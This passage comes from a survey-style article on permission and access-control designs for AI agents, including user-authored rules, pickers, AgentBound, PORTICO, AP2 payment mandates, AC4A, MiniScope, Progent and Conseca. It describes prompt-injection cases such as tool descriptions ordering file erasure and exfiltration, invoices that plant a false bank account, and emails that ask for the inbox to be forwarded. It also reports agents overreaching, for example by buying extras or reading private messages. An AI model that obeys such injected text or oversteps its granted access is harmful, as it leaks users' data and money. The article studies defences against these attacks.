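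Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with 113 US residents who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

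The participants belonged to one of three groups:

- In the per-action group, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- In the automatic review group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the standing rules group, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

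| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most required actions proceed. Standing rules led to about 40% fewer prompts than per-action approval but did not reliably reduce the total time spent on decisions.

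The rules settled few actions without a prompt, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for every category. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 199 led to a prompt. Participants approved 133 of these, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 went ahead.

Participants with standing rules approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than the other groups. For example, they approved 74% of the agent's requests to read private messages, compared with 35% under per-action approval and 43% under automatic review. A selection effect could explain part of this difference, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompt. But it can't explain the overall result, because the share of overreach blocked includes everything that "never" rules stopped.

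Yan's study does not explain why these participants approved more. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, or seen a prompt as a sign that the system was working as they had asked. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so this feeling did not reliably indicate how much overreach they stopped.

Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what each person wanted. All 31 participants with standing rules who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Those who found the call helpful did not make a mistake by allowing it. This argument is weaker for requests to read private messages or bank transactions, but the simulation involved no real messages or money.

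The four categories were so broad that "never spend money" would have blocked the requested airport ride, which made "ask" a reasonable choice for spending. But every action involving private information was overreach, and "never" would have stopped them all without affecting the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. They could not know in advance what the agent would request, and may have wanted to be able to approve some of it.

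Assignment was not fully random because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing rules group. The original random sample gave a similar result, but it had only 16 people in that group. The study also provides little evidence about fully automatic review, because its model passed every case of overreach to the participant, whereas the classifier in Claude Code can block an action itself.

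Broad rules also need software that can identify what each tool does. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to classify each tool by its name, description and input format. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. The experiment avoided these errors because Yan had set the category of every action beforehand. The program also classifies whole tools instead of individual calls, so an email to the user's sister and one to a stranger would fall under the same rule.

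### Learning from earlier decisions

If people don't want to write permission rules, a system could try to learn them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions and used the results to build an assistant that predicts their future choices. Accurate predictions could spare users some prompts without applying the same policy to everyone.

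According to Salerno and colleagues, a problem with this approach is that a record of clicks doesn't show why a user keeps approving the same request. The user may want the agent to have that access, or may just be tired or in a hurry. An assistant trained on such a record could therefore turn a user's fatigue into standing access.

Yan suggests a more limited use of past decisions. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person and continue to ask about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the rule, which adds a prompt, but that prompt is specific and could replace many later ones.

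Brigham and colleagues built a system for comparing designs like these and used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios with three types of simulated user. They found that input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding. But no design was best in every situation, and they concluded that designers had to take permission fatigue into account. According to Yan, one of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, which did not always suit later cases.

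Simulated users make it practical to try many designs, but they behave only as the researchers model them, so they can miss behavior the researchers don't expect. For example, most of Yan's participants did not use "never" for private information they had no reason to share, which a designer might not have predicted.

### Approving a choice or making one

In each of these arrangements, the agent proposes the file to delete, the person to email or the item to buy, and the user's rule, a model or the user then allows or blocks the action. None of them is a picker, because the user doesn't make the selection. Yan's participants, for example, could allow or deny the deletion of an old timesheet, but they did not select the timesheet. A 97% approval rate for such proposals doesn't show how carefully people would choose a file from a list. The studies also don't measure how many prompts would become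 unnecessary if choosing the file gave the agent access to it.

The closest evidence comes from the plans that Claude Code can show users before it starts a task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem more willing to disagree when the question is about the work they asked for. But a developer may reject a plan simply because they would write the code differently, so the figure does not show that people notice security risks in plans.

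## Granting an agent access by selecting resources and completing its actions

A user can select a file for an agent instead of approving the agent's choice. Attaching an invoice to a request gives the agent permission to read it, and pressing Send on a message the agent drafted gives permission to send it, so the system doesn't need to prompt for either. However, all three conditions for treating a user's action as permission are harder to meet with agents.

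### What changes when an agent acts for the user

An agent often chooses the resources itself, so the user's action no longer identifies them. A user who writes "send the invoice to my accountant" has not selected a specific file or address, and the agent may find three invoices and two accountants.

An agent can also work while the user is away. The user can't check a screen or press a button then, so the agent has to rely on standing access. For example, someone might ask an agent once to file receipts as they arrive, and the agent may then read their email for months. This makes it hard to ensure that the agent gets no more access than the user's request authorized.

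User-driven access control requires that the user actually perform the action that grants access. An agent that operates the screen threatens this condition, because if it can tap inside a photo picker, it can select photos itself and the picker no longer protects the library.

### Telling agent input from human input

ServiceOS, the research system behind access control gadgets, accepted input only from physical devices, so software could not press a gadget. Browsers have a weaker rule. According to WebKit's *The User Activation API*, some functions, such as sharing content from a page, work only in direct response to a user's click or tap. Clicks generated by the page's own code don't count. But many agents that control the whole browser send their clicks through its debugging interface, and the browser passes these on to the page as genuine input.

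Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents. Most of the least restrictive ones appeared to let the agent use the browser as a person would. A malicious page could then use prompt injection to make the agent act on other sites, which browsers normally prevent pages from doing. The researchers demonstrated data theft in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. When the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the agent copied content from another site embedded in that page into the attacker's form. They also found the conditions for forging user actions on other sites, but did not demonstrate a complete attack of that kind.

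Websites can try to recognise agents by their behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. Agents can also identify themselves by signing their requests, but this is voluntary. Wang and colleagues note that future agents may behave more like people, so a site that treats human-looking clicks as permission would be guessing that a person made them.

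An operating system can do better by giving agents a separate way to act. On Android, malicious apps can mimic a user's taps through the accessibility interface, as MITRE ATT&amp;CK's *Input Injection* describes. Google's *Android Computer Control* sets out a different route for assistants that phone makers preinstall:

1. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps.
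3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots of them and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, and the user can also ask to take over.

Because the assistant works on its own virtual display, Android should be able to tell its taps from the user's. The guide does not explain whether a photo picker or location button would accept a tap on that display. For a tap to count as the user's permission, these controls would have to ignore the assistant's taps and wait for the user to take over.

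WebMCP, a proposed web standard, makes a similar distinction for online forms, which a website can offer to agents as tools. When an agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the form, keeps it visible and leaves the user to click Submit (Klepper, *Declarative API*, 2026). The site can check a flag called `agentInvoked` to see whether an agent triggered the form. The site can also add a setting called `toolautosubmit`, which submits the form without the user's click, so the website decides whether the user must click Submit. An agent that ignores the tool and clicks Submit on the page would probably not set `agentInvoked`.

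WebMCP is still experimental. It entered public trials in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). As of June 2026, no browser supported the form settings by default, according to Web Platform DX's *Form-associated WebMCP attributes*.

### Attachments and cloud files

Attaching a file to a request works like a powerbox, with the agent in place of the app. The user knows why they are attaching the file because they are writing the request at the same time. The agent's service may keep a copy, as an app can keep a photo the user chose in a picker.

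Google Drive offers a similar choice for files stored online. A service that connects an agent to Drive can request access to everything, or it can combine a narrower permission called `drive.file` with Google Picker, a selection screen that Google runs. With the narrower permission, the service can open only files that it created or that the user selected or opened with it. The user agrees to the connection once, and each selection then adds a file without another permission prompt. This is standing access, so a file the user picked for one task remains available for the next.

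An agent that has to find one clause among thousands of contracts needs more than per-file access, as other search tools do. For simpler searches, an agent could open a file picker at the results for "March invoice" and let the user tap the right file. Apps can open Android's photo picker at search results in the same way.

### Documents open beside the agent

A user can also designate a document by working on it. *CrabOS* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes an operating system that people and AI agents share. The system records the open page, the selected text and the cursor position, and agents can refer to these directly. If the user writes "continue editing this page", the agent doesn't have to identify the page from a screenshot.

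CrabOS puts every request for a system function through the same checks, whether it comes from a person, an app or an agent. It identifies who made the request, works out what the request involves and checks it against the permission limits. It then waits for the user's authorisation, if necessary, before passing the request to the right service. CrabOS assigns the identities itself, so an agent can't claim to be the user. Yang and Ma suggest that CrabOS could directly allow a person's request to change the document they are editing, but require further authorisation for a broad change that an AI initiates.

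The evidence for CrabOS consists of case studies of features such as memory management and handing work between people and agents. Yang and Ma do not measure its security or count the prompts it would avoid. Developers also have to adapt existing apps before they can share documents in this way. An open document is a weaker sign of intent than an attachment, because someone may have a bank statement open beside a draft email without wanting an agent to use both.

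Chrome's agent can use pages that the user explicitly shares, but it also needs sites that the user hasn't opened. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a check that decides which sites are relevant to the task. The design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. The agent can't see embedded content, such as advertisements, from unrelated sites. The first version kept only a list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Because the check judges relevance automatically, the user's selection covers only part of the agent's access.

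### Choosing a working folder

For work on a whole project, the user can select a folder instead of attaching files. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, apply this idea to MCP servers, programs that provide tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all of the user's access. AgentBound restricts them as follows:

1. The server's developer lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files, in a document called a manifest.
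2. When the agent starts the server, the user sees a consent dialog. There they approve a particular directory, as read-only or read-write, or the exact web address that the server may contact.
3. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that provides only the approved access.
4. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't include, AgentBound stops the server.

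In the paper's example, an agent writes documentation for some code. It has permission to read the code's directory, change one README file and visit one documentation site. An attacker alters a tool's description to instruct the agent to erase each file it reads and send the contents to another website. Both attempts fail because the container makes the code read-only and blocks the other site.

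The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and found that 74.1% of the servers needed to read files. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but most did not reply, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to rest on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched these on 96.5% of individual capabilities.

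AgentBound blocked nine attacks that needed more than the approved access. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac, plus a fraction of a second when a server started. But it couldn't stop attacks that used only approved access. In one test, a tool's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address, using a connection the user had already allowed.

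One tester gave all the consent in these experiments, so the results don't show which directories ordinary users would approve. The consent dialog names a specific directory, but it is still a permission prompt. A folder chooser could replace it by treating the user's selection as the grant. Users could still select too much, as they can when a website requests a folder.

### Ending access when a phase of work ends

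Access to a folder can outlast the task, as it did in the old Claude Cowork sessions that Michael and Roesner reopened. It can also outlast its purpose within a single task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, addresses this problem with PORTICO, a program that controls a coding agent's access to its tools. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and has to make a matching change in `src/serialization.py`:

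1. A written contract for the task gives the agent access to the first file and its test. The contract also lets the agent request the second file, and it forbids some others.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues handles, temporary references that let the agent read and edit that file.
3. The agent uses the handles to make the change.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it withdraws the handles.
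5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO uses trusted events to determine whether an agent keeps its access, such as a test result, a change of workflow phase or a person's decision to withdraw access. An agent can't keep its access by claiming that it still has work to do.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same points but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of the task. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO refused all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times. In six further tests of writing to a file through an old handle, PORTICO blocked every attempt and the other version blocked none. Because the tests prompted or scripted the attempts, the results show that withdrawal works as designed but not how often agents misuse old access.

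Stricter limits also made agents less successful. In 185 coding runs, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. In a separate test on real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early, and some agents failed to request it again. Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this takes. The tests did not cover online services such as email.

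For everyday tasks, a user's action could end an agent's access. For example, the system could withdraw the agent's access to an attached file when the user presses Send. The system could not remove what the agent had already read, which may remain in the conversation.

### Send, Pay and Merge as approval

An agent can prepare an action and leave the last step to the user. Parker writes that Chrome's agent tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message, and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In a shopping example, the agent puts a T-shirt in the cart and then offers the user a "Take over task" button.

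If the agent asks for permission, the user answers a question about something the agent will do, whereas a user who completes the step presses the purchase button themselves, on a page that shows the price and delivery address. Having the user complete the step avoids a separate prompt, but it still depends on Chrome detecting that the step is sensitive. A mail service could enforce the pause more reliably by letting agents write drafts but not send them.

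Many software teams already work like this. A coding agent puts its changes in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the main version. A developer reviews the changes and presses Merge. If the project's settings prevent the agent from merging, the developer approves a specific change with that click instead of approving a series of commands.

The user's final click can approve only effects that have not happened yet. An email draft isn't sent until the user presses Send, but by then the agent has already read the files it used. A project's automated tests may run the agent's code before anyone merges it. Approval at the end therefore works best alongside limits on access at the start. A person who sends forty agent-written drafts a day may also stop reading them before pressing Send, just as people stop reading permission prompts.

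### Signing an exact purchase

For a payment, the merchant and the payment provider also need to know that the user approved it. Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the introduction to AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies the following process:

1. The agent chooses the products, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that describes the purchase.
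2. The agent prepares two mandates, documents that authorise the purchase and the payment.
3. A Trusted Surface shows the purchase to the user. If the user approves it, the Trusted Surface returns the signed mandates to the agent.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and supplies a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the purchase mandate. The merchant checks that the mandate matches its original checkout before completing the sale.

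Both mandates include a code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. An agent therefore can't reuse the user's approval to pay for a different checkout, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains. The protocol also forbids using a language model to run the Trusted Surface, because a compromised agent might otherwise show the user one purchase and have them sign another.

If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the companies involved check it against the limits. AP2 recommends that the user's authorisation expire as soon as the task allows. This arrangement resembles a scheduled grant, and it works only if software enforces the limits. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that version 0.2.0 did not enforce restrictions on who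 could receive the money.

A valid signature doesn't show that the agent made a good choice. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) edited a merchant's listing to include a claim about stock or a product's relation to other models. In 73.3% of tests with one of Google's smaller models, this led the agent to choose a more expensive product than it otherwise would have. The purchase still passed the protocol's checks. A user reviewing it would see the correct product and price, but might not know that the agent had rejected a cheaper one.

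### Showing what will really happen

A click on Send or Pay is useful as permission only if the screen shows what the software will do. The agent's summary is not enough, because the agent may be mistaken or following an injected instruction. It could write "Ready to send the invoice to Dana" above a draft that has a second attachment and a stranger's address behind Dana's name. A user who clicked Send would not have agreed to send that message. The mail program should therefore build the final screen from the message itself and show the full addresses, all the attachments and the complete text.

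Louck and colleagues showed that this problem also affects purchases. In 56% of tests, another attack led the agent to assemble a cart that did not match the products the user had seen. Their defence compares each item in the cart with the original listing and blocks any mismatch. In their tests, it caught these attacks without blocking legitimate purchases.

The action also has to stay the same after the user approves it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that can require a person's approval before it sends out sensitive data. Each approval covers one recipient and the exact content, including the versions of the source files, and expires once the data is sent. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment, the approval no longer applies. A mail program could tie each press of Send to a specific message in the same way.

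Zhang reports that the system passed the safety checks in all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorised effects. The tests covered a particular setup, and Zhang does not treat them as evidence of how often the system would succeed elsewhere. The system can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding the data.

### Sending an invoice to an accountant

Suppose a user wants an agent to send a supplier's invoice to their accountant with a short summary. With per-call approval, the user must answer a permission prompt for each of the agent's six tool calls. In a user-driven design, the user selects the invoice and the accountant in system pickers and asks the agent to write the message. The user then checks the draft and presses Send.

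| Step | Per-call approval | User-driven design |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | Prompt to search the user's files | User picks the invoice |
| Read the invoice | Prompt | No further action |
| Find the accountant's address | Prompt to search the user's contacts | User picks the accountant |
| Write the draft | Prompt | No further action |
| Attach the invoice | Prompt | No further action |
| Send the message | Prompt | User presses Send |
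| Total | 6 prompts | 3 user acts and no prompts |

The number of prompts depends on the product. A product that lets agents search and read without asking would show only three, but it would give the agent much broader access. The user-driven design does not reveal the names of the user's other files or the rest of the address book.

The three user actions also take effort, including finding the invoice, which the agent would otherwise have done. For one short email, the user may save little time compared with writing it without the agent. The benefit grows with the number of files. If an agent needed separate calls to read and attach each of twelve invoices, per-call approval would produce 28 prompts: 24 for the invoices and one each for searching the files, searching the contacts, writing the draft and sending it. In the user-driven design, the user would select all twelve invoices in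 one visit to the picker, then choose the accountant and press Send as before.

### An instruction hidden in the invoice

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to attach the user's latest bank statement and send a copy to an outside address. Under per-call approval, the agent could propose these steps, and the user would have to notice that they weren't part of the task. In the user-driven design, the agent can't open the bank statement, add a recipient or send the message. This protection works only if the mail program lets the agent edit only the message text and the system ignores the agent's clicks on Send.

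The injected instruction can still change what the agent writes. The message could tell the accountant that the supplier has a new bank account and give the attacker's account number. The user chose the invoice and the accountant, so an access check would pass. AgentBound failed to stop the redirected cryptocurrency transfers for the same reason. The user might catch the false account number by comparing the draft with the invoice, but a busy person could easily miss it.

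The agent could also put the false number in the invoice if it had permission to edit the file. Read-only access prevents it from changing the original. The mail program should attach the file the user picked, not a copy the agent supplies.

The agent could also leak information it has already read. If it can use the web, it could include details from the invoice in the address of a page it requests. Chrome reduces this risk by allowing its agent to write only known, public web addresses, according to Parker. An agent that had read the bank statement earlier in the same conversation could copy figures from it into the message, even after losing access to the file. Starting a new conversation for each task would prevent this, as long as the agent kept no memories from the old one.

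Finally, the agent could ask the user for the bank statement. Seaborn thought that people would not select a sensitive file if a chooser appeared unexpectedly. But an agent can make the request seem normal by saying that the accountant needs the statement to check the payment. If the user believes this and picks the file, the system will treat the choice as permission. The mail program can still limit the damage by keeping the accountant as the only recipient, but this won't help if the agent can send the statement's contents through a web request.

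## Treating the user's written request as the grant

In the invoice example, the user had to find the invoice and the accountant in pickers, but many people use an agent to avoid such work. A system could save them the effort by treating the request as the permission. If a user typed "book the Tuesday flight with my work card", the agent would get the right to buy that flight with that card, without a picker or a prompt.

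### Naming a flight and tapping a photo

A tap on a photo picks out one photo, but a written phrase may fit several things. "The Tuesday flight" identifies one flight only if the user has already discussed it with the agent or if just one flight leaves that day. Otherwise it could mean any of a dozen flights, and perhaps more than one Tuesday. "My work card" is more precise, provided the user's wallet holds only one card with that label.

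In another respect, a written request is more precise than a tap, because it names an operation. An app that receives a photo can do anything with it, whereas a request to "book" a flight allows a purchase and a request to "find" one does not. Agents can still perform the wrong operation. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that buys a flight when the user only wanted to find one, and an agent that makes room for a meeting by deleting other events.

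Like a tap, a written request normally comes from the user, but it can also contain other people's instructions, which a tap can't. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trust the user's instructions but not the whole prompt. For example, a user might paste in a customer's message for the agent to summarise, and the message might contain an instruction to delete all emails.

Picking an item and writing a request differ most in how the system works out what the user meant. A photo picker matches the position of the tap to a photo. When a user types `cat < foo.txt`, the shell looks up the name by fixed rules. A written request needs a language model to interpret it, which may interpret the same request differently another time. If that model is the agent itself, the agent in effect decides what it may do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with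 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

A request therefore designates whatever the system can match to exactly one thing, such as the only card labelled "work". Anything else in the request is a description that leaves a choice open. If four flights leave on Tuesday, a picker listing those four would let the user choose one with a single tap.

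### When an email supplies the details

Some requests specify almost nothing about what the agent should do. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. While reading those messages, the agent finds one with an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com.

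The user's written request identifies Alice's email exactly, but on its own it justifies only finding and reading that email. Permission to read other messages and post on Slack has to come from Alice's text, which reaches the agent the same way as the attacker's text. The agent can't finish the task unless the system lets emails add permissions, and then the attacker could add some too.

The system should not trust Alice just because the user chose her email. The user may not have read it, and an attacker may have taken over Alice's account. The request resembles a click on a phishing link, where the user performs the action but somebody else chooses the destination.

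### AC4A: matching words to a tree of resources

Sharma and Grossman's system, AC4A, describes permissions in terms of the things an agent may use, whichever tool it uses to reach them. To let an agent check the user's schedule for July, it works as follows:

1. The calendar's developer arranges its contents as a tree, in which years contain months and months contain days. The developer also defines actions, such as read, write and create.
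2. The user types a description of the access, such as permission to see the calendar for July 2026.
3. A model turns this into a formal permission: `Year(2026)::Month(July)`, read.
4. The user reviews the permission and can change it before it takes effect.
5. When the agent calls the calendar, code supplied by the developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

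The permission covers all of July but not August, and it does not let the agent add events. It also applies on the calendar's website, where AC4A hides anything the agent isn't allowed to see.

This approach suits requests that name specific items. A permission can cover one flight, such as `Flight("DL 1847")`, or one credit card, but it can't yet express a condition such as "any purchase under $200". Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to a date to move one event could later delete another event on that date.

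AC4A can also infer permissions from the task. In its Infer mode, a model works out which permissions a blocked call needs and waits for the user to approve them. In its YOLO mode, the system grants whatever the model infers, which Sharma and Grossman describe as not secure at all.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of service permissions

Services such as Gmail already divide access into OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets an app use part of an account without the user's password, and each scope permits a fixed set of calls. MiniScope uses these scopes instead of asking developers to describe their resources again:

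1. It reads each service's public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope that permits everything another one does, and more, goes above it.
2. The agent turns the user's request into a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the user has not already granted these scopes, MiniScope asks whether to allow them once, for this session or always.
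5. MiniScope checks each call before adding the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

The solver gives each scope *v* a value x_v, which is 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it does not. It then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it permits.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan contains two calls. The narrowest scope for the first permits five calls, and the narrowest for the second permits six others. A third scope permits eight calls, including both that the plan needs. The solver selects the third scope, because the other two together would permit eleven. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 calls are available through more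 than one branch of the hierarchy.

Counting calls is a crude measure of risk, since deleting an email counts the same as listing one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If two sets have the same number of calls, the count gives no reason to prefer the less harmful one.

More importantly, the solver starts from the agent's plan, not the user's words. If a hidden instruction adds a deletion to the plan, the solver finds the smallest permission that allows the deletion. The user then has to notice that a request to answer an email led to a prompt for full access to Gmail. Scopes also can't restrict a call to one recipient, so an agent with permission to send a Slack message can usually send it to anyone in the workspace.

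### Writing the policy before reading outside data

Other systems have a model write rules for the task while it has seen only text that the system trusts. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, so a malicious email can't argue with the check. In Progent, this works as follows:

1. A model receives the user's request and a list of the available tools, and writes the first policy. For Alice's email, the policy allows only a search for a message with that sender and subject.
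2. Code compares each tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the data that the call returned.
4. If so, the model reads the data and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver compares the calls that the two policies allow. If the new policy allows nothing extra, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

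Once the agent has read Alice's list, the model proposes adding access to recent emails and Slack, which needs approval. When the agent then finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model restricts posts to that name, which needs no approval because it only narrows the policy. The instruction to forward the inbox may lead the model to propose permission to send email, but the solver will detect the expansion, and the reviewer can refuse it.

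*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a stricter system called Conseca. Its model receives the request and some context the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses, but never the contents of emails. The model then writes one policy for the whole task, with a readable reason for each rule.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send messages only from Alice to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids it to delete anything. The subject rule is a reasonable reading of her request, but it would block a reply to an urgent email whose subject lacked that word. Tsai and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that the model can't predict which actions to allow when the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests.

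*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order of steps to coding agents. Its system limits the permissions for the whole task before any text from the project is available, and helper agents can receive only part of those permissions.

### How the systems performed

| System | Test | Attacks | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Demonstrations with a game and a flight booking | No success rate | No success rate | Four grants to book one flight |
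| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real apps | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more delay; prompts for 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Progent | AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many completed as without Progent | 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| Progent | ASB, a second set with ten types of agent | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many completed as without Progent | No separate figure |
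| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer | Blocked one injected instruction in all but one type of task | 12.0 completed, compared with 14.0 without a policy | Up to several seconds to write each policy |

Progent provides the strongest evidence that a written request can serve as a grant. Its initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most requests in that test contained enough detail to exclude most harmful actions. The 1.0% result also did not depend on a careful user, because Shi and colleagues had the system accept every expansion automatically. Attacks designed to manipulate the policy model raised the success rate only slightly.

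But in the AgentDojo test, the agent could always use read-only tools that Shi and colleagues considered harmless, so the results provide little evidence about whether a request can limit what an agent reads. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent to a different hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Such an attack could also make an agent book a worse flight on the right Tuesday. In ASB, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

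In Conseca's preliminary results, the agent sometimes failed because the policy was too narrow and blocked a harmless step the agent didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. A fixed policy that banned only deletion allowed about as many tasks (12.2) but did not stop the injected instruction to forward emails about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, which is the same hard case as Alice's list.

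AC4A's flight-booking test covered enforcement but not the translation of language into permissions. Sharma and Grossman created the permissions by hand and deliberately triggered the forbidden calls. The system correctly refused to show July when the agent had access only to June, and withheld the credit card until the user granted access to it. Someone also has to keep the mapping for each app or website up to date, which the researchers consider the main practical limitation.

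MiniScope's evaluation shows why it may be better to let a solver choose the scopes. When Zhu and colleagues gave that task to five models from 2024 and 2025, the commercial ones found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%. The solver also found excess access in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that permitted 50 calls, including ones that change or delete data, although its read-only tools needed scopes that permitted only 32.

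### Predicting what a user would allow

All these systems start from the current task. Wu and colleagues' predictor also uses past choices by the user and similar people. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants saw which data the assistant asked for and chose whether to share it always, just this time, not this time or never. In five of the requests, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

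These mistakes made people more cautious. The share of participants who chose "always" at least once fell from 82.8% for correct requests to 74.4% for those with a mistake, while the share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. There were fewer requests with mistakes, so participants had fewer chances to choose either option, which could explain some of the fall but makes the rise more convincing. But participants missed some mistakes, and when they wrongly believed that the assistant needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time.

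The researchers predicted decisions by giving a language model each person's earlier answers and some facts about them, such as their age and attitude to privacy. They added suggestions from collaborative filtering, the method that shopping sites use to recommend what similar customers bought. They tested the predictor on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions by 181 participants. It was correct 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of cases in which it was most confident.

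These figures are less impressive given that a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, because participants chose "always" in that share of these decisions. Without any earlier answers from the user, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, although it did withhold most of the data that people wanted to keep private. With answers to between one and four requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it would have shared 15% of the items that participants had said never to share.

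Prediction was least accurate for sensitive data, at 59.1% for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. Most errors with payment details were refusals to share, which would stop a booking but not leak a card number. The more dangerous errors involved employment details and travel history, where the predictor would have shared 28.6% of what people wanted to withhold. The predictor also worked badly for people whose choices varied. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life but not in others.

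A user who types "with my work card" has answered the kind of question that the predictor handles worst, so the request is better evidence of permission than a history of earlier choices. A prediction is closer to a standing rule that the user never wrote, and it does not meet the conditions for user-driven access because the user has done nothing in the current task to select the data.

### The dispute over inferred permission

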